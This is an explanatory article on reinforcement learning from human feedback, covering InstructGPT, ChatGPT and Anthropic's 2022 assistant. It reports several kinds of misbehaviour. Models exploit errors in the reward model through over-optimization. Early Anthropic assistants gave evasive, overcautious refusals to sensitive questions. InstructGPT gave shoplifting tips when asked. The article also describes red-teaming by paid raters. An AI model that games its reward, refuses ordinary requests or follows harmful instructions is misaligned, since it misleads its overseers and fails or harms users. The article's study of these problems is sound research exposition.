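# InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the spread of RLHF to deployed AI assistants

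## How a text predictor is trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on people's judgments of its output. People compare answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Companies use RLHF to turn raw language models, which only continue text, into assistants that answer questions and carry out requests. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method widely known in January 2022. Anthropic's first assistant, DeepMind's Sparrow and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed later that year.

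The method is older than the chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. The agents needed feedback on less than 1% of what they did. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text, where 5,000 comparisons were enough to shift a model's prose toward a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. Its summaries beat human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, while those of a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, did so in 43%.

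### What a base model does

A language model works on text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any stretch of text it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

$$\pi(x_1 \dots x_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi(x_k \mid x_1 \dots x_{k-1})$$

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a very large collection of web pages and books. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A model with only this training is called a base model. It writes by sampling a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating.

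A text predictor treats an instruction as the opening of a document and continues the document. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, gives the standard example. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," it produced four more requests of the same kind, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained that the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." A request like this could easily appear on a webpage in a list of similar requests, so adding more of them is a good continuation.

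In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues call the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a webpage is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs to explain the moon landing, for example, and a user can often draw it out by starting the prompt with a few worked examples. OpenAI accordingly described its InstructGPT training as something that "unlocks" existing capabilities. That training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, which left little room to teach the model anything new.

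### Imitating good answers

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into a usable assistant. InstructGPT popularised a three-step form of it that starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers pay people, called raters, to write example answers or judge a model's answers. In this first step, raters write good responses to a set of prompts. The model then trains on these examples much as it did in pretraining, by predicting the next token, but each document is now a request followed by a proper answer. After enough of them, an answer becomes the likely continuation of a request.

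Stiennon and colleagues give several reasons for not stopping at training a model to imitate human-written examples. Imitation training penalises the model for departing from the example text regardless of how much the departure matters, so an invented fact and a harmless synonym can receive the same penalty. It also teaches the model to reproduce weak examples along with strong ones. And a model trained only to continue human text can make mistakes when it has to continue its own.

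Demonstrations are also limited because people can recognise many things they cannot demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues had met this problem in robotics. People could not show a simulated robot with an unfamiliar body how to do a backflip by moving its joints, but they could say which of two attempts looked more like one. About an hour of these judgments was enough to train the robot to do a backflip.

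### Learning to predict the raters' choices

In the second step, raters see a prompt with two or more answers from the model and say which they prefer. Comparisons avoid two problems with numerical ratings, which would seem more informative and which Ziegler and colleagues used at first. Two competent raters would use the 1-to-10 scale differently, and the ratings drifted as the model's output changed.

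From these choices the developer trains a reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and answer in place of token probabilities. The difference between two scores stands for the odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. For one comparison, the quantity that training tries to make small is

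$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the answer the rater preferred and 0.2 to the one the rater rejected. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the reward model gave the rater's choice a probability of 73%. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater had preferred the other answer, the reward model would have given that choice a probability of only 27%, and the loss would have been 1.31. Over thousands of comparisons, training produces larger score differences where raters agree than where they split.

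The formula is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise contests. Christiano and colleagues liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the gaps matter, adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, and a reward of 2.0 can be interpreted only relative to the scores of other answers. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point at the average score of human-written summaries.

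The data are noisy. In Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, researchers on the project agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so no reward model could match every judgment. Developers worry more about raters' shortcuts than about carelessness, because a reward model learns the shortcuts too. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiments, the trained model copied whole sentences from news articles 98% of the time, yet raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 84% of the articles. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and the researchers suspected that raters checked for copying because the check is quick. They called the result a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the raters evaluated. Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising raters more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and raised agreement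 between raters and researchers to 77%.

### Training against the reward model

The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human rater takes part in this loop, which makes the method affordable. Ziegler and colleagues ran the loop for two million generated texts using at most 60,000 human comparisons.

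The usual algorithm for the updates is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between sampling a batch of the model's output and making several passes of updates on that batch. It clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, typically to within 20% of 1, so that moving the ratio further in a single update does not improve the training objective.

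If nothing limits this loop, it will eventually find text that scores well but reads badly, because the reward model is an approximation fitted to a limited number of comparisons on a limited range of text. Stiennon and colleagues measured this effect, called over-optimization, by training a series of models against the same reward model, some lightly and some hard, and having raters compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, until its scores ran opposite to their preferences. One post came from a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, and an over-optimized model's summary of it began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The model's summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a quarrel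 with a roommate used much the same phrases, including the closing "pls halp".

The standard defence is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. In place of the raw score $r$, training maximises

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The logarithm is zero when both give the answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour answers that the starting model would seldom have written. Its average over the trained model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and hence the name KL penalty. The number β sets the price.

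If β = 0.02, an answer that scores 2.0 with a log-ratio of 30 nets 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, and one that scores 2.3 with a log-ratio of 60 nets 2.3 − 1.2 = 1.1. The second answer has the higher raw score, but the penalty puts the first ahead. The log-ratio adds up over the whole answer, so a large total can come from modest changes to each token. A log-ratio of 30 spread evenly across 100 tokens makes each token about 1.35 times as probable as before.

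The KL penalty limits how far the model drifts from a fixed reference model. PPO's clipping does not, because it compares the model only with its own version from just before the update, and many small changes can still add up to a large one. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the model from collapsing onto a few stock answers and to keep its output close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. Ziegler and colleagues add that in their style experiments the penalty also had to keep the text coherent, since raters judged only style. When they removed it and trained for positive sentiment, the model's continuations of a novel turned into strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

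A bug in the same project showed that the KL penalty keeps text readable by holding the model close to its starting point, but that the quality of the text depends on the reward. The bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish, but the model instead wrote fluent text that was as bad as possible by the raters' standards, which meant sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

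The penalty is also a price and never a wall. Ziegler and colleagues give the form of the model that would maximise $R$ exactly:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Raising an answer's score by β multiplies its probability, relative to other answers, by about 2.7. If β is 0.02 and the reward model overrates an answer by 0.1, that answer becomes roughly 150 times as probable as it should be. A larger β reduces the effect of such errors but reduces the wanted improvements equally. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

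### Helpful, honest, harmless

Raters also need a standard for what to prefer. The standard is fairly clear for summaries, but an assistant that accepts any request needs a broader one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, set out the standard that other laboratories borrowed. It defined an AI system as "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Such a system always tries to do what is in people's best interests, to give them accurate information and avoid deceiving them, and to avoid doing anything that harms them. For example, it asks follow-up questions when a request is unclear, admits uncertainty, and politely refuses to help build a bomb.

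Askell and colleagues called the terms of their definition "subtle and ambiguous", but chose them because they are simple, easy to remember and seem to cover most of what people want from such a system. They also thought a broad definition would let testers try anything on a model and find failures that a narrow test would miss. The three terms are not independent. If withholding a benefit counts as harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness merge, and honesty follows from them insofar as people value it. The separate names mark kinds of failure that deserve separate attention. Askell and colleagues also considered a fourth term, "handleable", meaning responsive to feedback and instructions. Because the definition is loose, whoever deploys the assistant has to decide what the words mean in a given case and answer for that decision.

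Many of those cases are conflicts, such as when an assistant can't give someone honest help without hurting their feelings. Askell and colleagues consider such a conflict superficial if helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all come down to one person's interests, because the assistant then only has to do what serves that person best. Conflicts between people are harder to resolve. Helping a user build a bomb, for example, harms the people the user means to attack, so no assistant can fully serve both. Since any two people have at least some conflicting desires or values, a developer has to choose whom the assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless towards.

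### Honesty and truthfulness

Strictly speaking, honesty means saying what one believes and truthfulness means saying what is true, so a witness who misremembers the colour of a car is honest but wrong. Askell and colleagues include some of both in "honest". They want an assistant to give accurate information and express confidence that matches its record, so that claims it makes with 80% certainty are right 80% of the time. They also want it to be candid about its own abilities and, as far as possible, its internal state. Imitating an honest expert is not enough for that, because a model can still imply that it is able to book a flight when it cannot.

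Ouyang and colleagues adopted the terms helpful, honest and harmless for InstructGPT, but they could not measure honesty. They would have had to compare the model's output with its "belief" about the right answer, and they had no way to infer beliefs from what they called "a big black box". They measured truthfulness instead. They counted how often the model made things up when the prompt already contained the facts, and they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods.

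Given time and knowledge, raters can check an answer against the facts, but they cannot check it against anything inside the model. Their comparisons therefore reward answers they believe are true, and a false answer that convinces them enters the loss formula as the preferred one.

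## InstructGPT and ChatGPT as OpenAI trained them

OpenAI made InstructGPT by applying the three steps to GPT-3, largely with prompts from its customers. Earlier RLHF work on text had kept to one kind of task at a time, such as summarizing Reddit posts. Customers of OpenAI's API, the paid service through which developers send text to its models, made more varied requests. Of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for the reward model, 46% were requests for new text such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas and 8% were chat.

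### The raters and their rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test that measured how closely they agreed with OpenAI's researchers on which passages were sensitive and how to rank answers. It also assessed how well they answered delicate prompts.

Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so the raters wrote the first prompts themselves. OpenAI used these to train an early supervised model, which customers could try from January 2021. The main source of later prompts was the text customers typed into that model's test page. OpenAI showed them a notice about this use, took at most about 200 prompts from each customer, and used some customers' prompts only for testing.

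The supervised step used about 13,000 prompts, nearly nine in ten of them written by raters. The reward model used 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. Reinforcement learning used 31,000, all from customers.

To collect more comparisons per prompt, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers at once instead of choosing between two. A ranking of K answers gives one comparison for each pair, or K(K − 1)/2 in total, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. OpenAI dropped tied pairs, so rankings with ties yielded fewer.

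Those 36 comparisons are not independent, since each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted, matching its training examples so closely that it predicted new choices less well. They solved this by training on all the pairs from a prompt in a single update, with the loss averaged over them. This also saves computation, because the reward model scores each of the nine answers only once and all 36 differences are calculated from those scores.

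OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even to train the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT. A larger reward model might have predicted raters' choices better, but its training was unstable and it would have made reinforcement learning require much more compute. During reinforcement learning, the model generated about 256,000 answers, with the KL penalty coefficient, β, set to 0.02. Raters scored models poorly when they were trained with β at 0 or 2.

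### How much better raters found it

OpenAI trained InstructGPT at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Raters then compared the models' answers to prompts from customers OpenAI had set aside for testing. 85% of the time, they preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size. GPT-3 does better when the prompt opens with worked examples, so two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the opening that best made it follow instructions. With the best opening they found added to GPT-3's prompts, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT 71% of the time. Raters even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

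The comparison could have been unfair to GPT-3, because customers had written the test prompts for an instruction-following model. Ouyang and colleagues repeated it on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results barely changed. They also worried that the judges were the people whose preferences had trained the model. A second group of raters, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This group came from the same two suppliers, though, so the result is only weak evidence of what people other than similar contractors would prefer.

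Raters also preferred InstructGPT to two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, large public collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. They chose InstructGPT over the FLAN version 78% of the time and over the T0 version 79% of the time. Academic tasks lean towards classification and question answering because a program can grade them, but these two kinds of task made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

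InstructGPT also improved on some kinds of prompts that raters had rarely worked on. It could answer questions about computer code and write a story in French on request, although at least 96% of its training data was in English. These gains were inconsistent. When asked in Swedish for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote the story in English and kept calling the frog "the groda".

The clearest result on truthfulness comes from tasks such as summarization, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt. InstructGPT made something up in 21% of these answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence from TruthfulQA is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. There, the researchers report that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but human evaluation showed only "small but significant improvements", and the smallest InstructGPT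 did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its size. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores had overstated the gains.

InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for it. Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue passages from the web and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation, InstructGPT averaged 0.196 and GPT-3 0.233. Without that request, the two scored about the same, at 0.234 and 0.231. When the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive language, InstructGPT averaged 0.400 and GPT-3 0.285, because InstructGPT was better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

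InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias. The test used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measured how strongly the model favoured one version. InstructGPT's preferences were about as strong as GPT-3's, and stronger when the prompt asked it to be respectful. They followed no clear pattern and seemed to have become stronger whether or not they matched a stereotype.

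### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some other tasks, a loss called an alignment tax. This loss matters commercially as well as technically, because developers may decide not to train a model to behave well if doing so makes it perform worse.

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the tax by adding a term to the objective:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\left[r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

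The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty, as before. The second is the goal of pretraining, to give real text a high probability, and γ sets its weight. The model therefore continues its pretraining during reinforcement learning. OpenAI used eight pieces of pretraining text for every answer in reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. The paper uses the name InstructGPT only for models trained this way.

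The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contains no worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
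| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The remedy recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, and raised the model's HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It recovered very little on DROP, although the gap nearly closed when the prompt included worked examples (33.3 against GPT-3's 35.3). OpenAI's announcement that "we don't have to compromise on GPT‑3's capabilities" was therefore too strong. Reinforcement learning also seems not to be the only source of the tax, because the supervised model had lost nearly as much on DROP.

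The researchers also tried a heavier KL penalty, a seemingly simpler remedy that likewise holds the model near its starting point. On the smallest model, raising β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, sharply reduced the reward and did not restore the lost scores. The scores probably did not recover because the penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve skills that those prompts never exercise.

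Training InstructGPT took much less computation than pretraining GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days and the supervised model took 4.9, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. These figures exclude the raters' work. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending money on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than spending it on larger ones.

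### Helpfulness first

The paper describes InstructGPT as aligned with what users intend. This is a narrower claim than "helpful, honest, harmless" suggests, because OpenAI told the raters producing training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed the order for the final evaluations because it "really" cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, so it graded the model by a standard it had not trained the model to meet.

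In one of the paper's examples, the models were given a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responded with more questions of the same kind, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical tips. GPT-3's response was safer only because it didn't answer the question. Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT's tendency to follow harmful instructions "perhaps the greatest limitation" of their models.

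OpenAI had fair reasons for not training InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests. Whether a text does harm depends on its use, and someone might want toxic sentences to train a toxicity filter. Raters saw only the prompt, not the intended use. Early on, OpenAI asked them to mark "potentially harmful" answers, but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork. A model trained to refuse might also start refusing innocent requests. But because OpenAI postponed the problem, InstructGPT showed that RLHF could make a model helpful without really testing whether it could make one harmless.

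The researchers also measured truthfulness instead of honesty, and some of the model's habits show why the difference matters. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT first said that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed some possibilities. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told raters to reward humility. If so, the hedging reflected what raters liked and didn't show users how sure the model was. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, some attributed to "experts".

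### Whose preferences

The InstructGPT paper has a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", which describes several groups that influenced the model. The raters provided the training data through their demonstrations and choices. The researchers shaped those choices by writing the instructions and ruling on hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied the prompts, and a customer's interests can differ from those of the people who use its product. A company might, for example, want a model that keeps users on its platform as long as possible. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks.

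Of the nineteen raters who answered a survey about themselves, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or over. Raters agreed about 73% of the time, but OpenAI had only one rater judge each of most comparisons, so the training data usually contained no record of where people disagreed. The reward model learned a kind of average, and Ouyang and colleagues doubt that an average is always the right target. For instance, they suggest that if a text mostly affects a minority, raters from that minority might deserve more weight.

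"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" claims to show that its method can align a model with one particular group for one particular use. It does not claim that OpenAI's raters, customers or researchers are the right source of preferences. The researchers think that no single model could suit everyone. They suggest building models that different groups can adjust to their own values, though each such model would still affect people outside the group.

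### The paper and the product

In January 2022, OpenAI described the RLHF method and announced that the resulting models were now the default on its API. However, according to a footnote, the deployed models were "updated versions" that used the same human feedback data but "a similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI promised to describe later.

OpenAI eventually disclosed how it had trained these models in an index for researchers. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the entries. Customers used two InstructGPT models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, for most of 2022. OpenAI had trained both by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations by raters and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7, a method it called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". Only text-davinci-003 was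 trained with a reward model and PPO.

The footnote and the index are consistent. Raters had scored each answer from 1 to 7 before ranking it, so the same data could be used for both methods. But FeedME imitates only the best answers, while RLHF also learns from the bad ones, so calling the difference slight understated it. For much of the year, many outside researchers attributed the quirks of text-davinci-002 to RLHF. They may have been partly right, because if any of the top-rated answers came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, imitating them would have passed on some of that model's tendencies.

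OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, ten months after announcing InstructGPT. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022), Jan Leike described it as largely equivalent to the models in the InstructGPT paper, and said that people rated it higher than its base model even though it was not "fundamentally more capable".

Comparing text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002 gives a rough idea of what reinforcement learning added, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two. Ye and colleagues tested both on standard language-understanding tasks. The newer model did about as well on most of them and worse on two, judging the sentiment of a text and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Text-davinci-002 did no better than its base model on most tasks and sometimes did worse, which is further evidence that supervised fine-tuning alone can cause an alignment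 tax.

Scale AI, which had supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003, also compared it with an older model in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*. The newer model was far better at classifying restaurant and shop reviews without examples, and it could write poems that rhymed. Its answers to the same prompts were also about 65% longer, and when asked to summarize a text in one sentence, it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for the older model.

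The models' opinions also shifted. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 questions from American opinion polls with those of 60 social groups, scoring a perfect match as 1. The original GPT-3 scored 0.77 for both liberals and conservatives. Text-davinci-002, trained with supervised fine-tuning, scored 0.77 for liberals and 0.75 for conservatives. Text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning, matched both groups less well, at 0.72 and 0.68, and had a wider tilt towards liberals. It tended to give one dominant view where a real group would be divided, and its answers implied an approval rating above 99% for Joe Biden.

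OpenAI's survey of raters included no one over 65, and Santurkar and colleagues found that the models represented people in that age group poorly. Base models, which had not learned from raters, also represented them poorly, so these results cannot establish whether the raters were the cause.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days after text-davinci-003. OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling" of InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods on a model from the newer GPT-3.5 series, with slightly different data. For the supervised step, raters (whom OpenAI now called AI trainers) wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue form.

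To train the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, and generated several alternatives for trainers to rank. This way, the reward model could learn what makes a good reply in the middle of a conversation, where a user may be following up or correcting a mistake. OpenAI then trained the chatbot with PPO and repeated the process several times. It did not say how many trainers or comparisons it used.

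OpenAI illustrated the difference with a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit. OpenAI had also tried to make ChatGPT refuse inappropriate requests, which the InstructGPT paper had left for later. OpenAI expected some harmful answers to get through and added a separate filter to catch some of them.

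Several of the faults OpenAI listed at launch resulted from the training method. ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible-sounding wrong answers, partly because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" beyond what trainers found convincing.

Supervised fine-tuning also makes it hard to train a model to be truthful, because the best answer depends on what the model learned in pretraining, while the example reflects what the trainer knows. If a trainer correctly writes the birth date of an obscure composer, a model that never learned the date in pretraining cannot learn from this example how to recall such dates, but it can learn to state one confidently, and will do so for other composers too. If a trainer instead writes "I don't know" where the model could have answered correctly, the model learns to withhold good answers. OpenAI found that training a model to be more cautious made it decline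 questions it could have answered correctly.

ChatGPT was also wordy and overused certain phrases, such as reminders that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. OpenAI blamed over-optimization and its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Even a mild preference for length can have a large effect. Suppose trainers choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A reward model that predicts this correctly will score the longer one 0.2 higher, since σ(0.2) is 0.55. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the formula for the ideal trained model multiplies the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real training stops well short of that ideal, but it also makes longer answers more likely.

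## Anthropic's and DeepMind's assistants of 2022

OpenAI had put off training InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic and DeepMind both worked on that problem in 2022, and both paid people to provoke their models into misbehaving. Anthropic described its assistant in April, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), and mostly let raters decide what counted as harmful. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, presented Sparrow in September and gave its raters written rules.

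### Anthropic's conversations

Anthropic's raters chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model that gave two replies at every turn. In one kind of conversation, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to make it misbehave, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery or provoking abusive language. There they picked the more harmful reply. Both kinds of conversation continued from the reply they picked.

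The replies came from three successive sources:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model, showing the best of (usually) 16 replies as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained with RLHF | 22,000 | none |

Most of the data came from American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Bai and colleagues decided which workers to keep based on the quality and variety of their conversations, without checking how often the workers' choices matched the researchers' own. They later found that the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stiennon and colleagues had reached 77% on summaries with much closer supervision. Anthropic was betting that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller,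 carefully checked one.

Anthropic used a technique called context distillation, where OpenAI had fine-tuned its model on answers written by raters. Anthropic placed some example conversations with a well-behaved assistant in front of the model's input, recorded the probabilities the model then gave to each next token, and trained the model to give the same probabilities without the examples. The trained model behaves much as if the examples were always in its prompt. The rest of the assistant's training was reinforcement learning with PPO.

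Anthropic's reward models, which it calls preference models, had up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for OpenAI's. Anthropic's KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1. Bai and colleagues thought they might not need the penalty, although OpenAI's models had done poorly without one.

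### Helpful against harmless

A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply in red-teaming conversations. Likewise, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. Both models therefore tended to score the wrong reply higher, rather than merely lacking relevant information. The two goals can conflict. When a user asks how to rob a bank, for example, a reply with a workable plan is both more helpful and more harmful.

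Reward models could learn to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness from a mixture of the data, perhaps by first identifying the type of request. Larger models did this better. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

It was hard to make the assistants both helpful and harmless. Red-teamers could easily get harmful replies from those trained only to be helpful, but many early versions trained for both goals gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

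Bai and colleagues blamed the way they had collected the red-teaming data. Raters always picked the worse reply and continued from it, so the conversations deteriorated. After the first turn, the data contained bad replies and worse ones, but hardly ever a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. The reward model could learn from this what an assistant should not do, and "I can't answer that" avoids all of it. That reply scores very well and is easy to learn, since the assistant only has to recognise a sensitive request. Helpfulness is harder to learn, so training pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness still had room to improve.

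The researchers had wanted something closer to a "hostage negotiator", their term for an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. They had asked raters to choose the worst replies because they also wanted to study how badly a model could behave. In early trials that asked for the least harmful reply instead, some raters got confused because they also had to provoke harmful behaviour.

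Anthropic made the assistant less evasive by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, but the training data still lacked examples of good replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues called the problem partially resolved, planned to collect the best replies in future, and advised other developers to do the same.

### Measuring over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues had measured over-optimization by having raters judge the trained models' output, which is slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues added a cheaper test. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against the first reward model and used the second only to check the results.

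If the assistant is really getting better, the two reward models' scores should rise together. They did for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model, which the assistant was trained against, gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the assistant was exploiting errors specific to the first. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. The test cannot detect errors that both halves share, such as a general preference among raters for longer answers.

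In comparisons by raters, too, the final assistant improved during training by less than its reward model predicted. Much of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single replies added to conversations that other models had produced, while raters talked with the new assistants from the start.

The same experiments turned up a regularity. For much of training, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change to the model, of size $\varepsilon$:

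$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx a\,\varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{gain in reward} \approx b\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{gain} \approx \frac{b}{\sqrt{a}}\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

The divergence is zero at the starting point and can never be negative, so the starting point is its minimum. A curve is almost flat near its minimum, so the divergence there grows only with the square of the change $\varepsilon$. Nothing had yet optimized the starting model for reward, so the reward is not flat there and changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$. If the reward has risen by one unit when the divergence reaches 4, it will have risen by two units at 16 and three at 36.

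Since this reasoning holds only for small changes, the pattern suggests that most RLHF training changes the model little. Drawing many answers from the starting model and keeping the best produces a similar curve. Bai and colleagues therefore conjecture that training in this range concentrates the model on things it could already do, and that new skills might show up as a departure from the line. OpenAI had described InstructGPT's training in much the same way.

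### Fresh feedback every week

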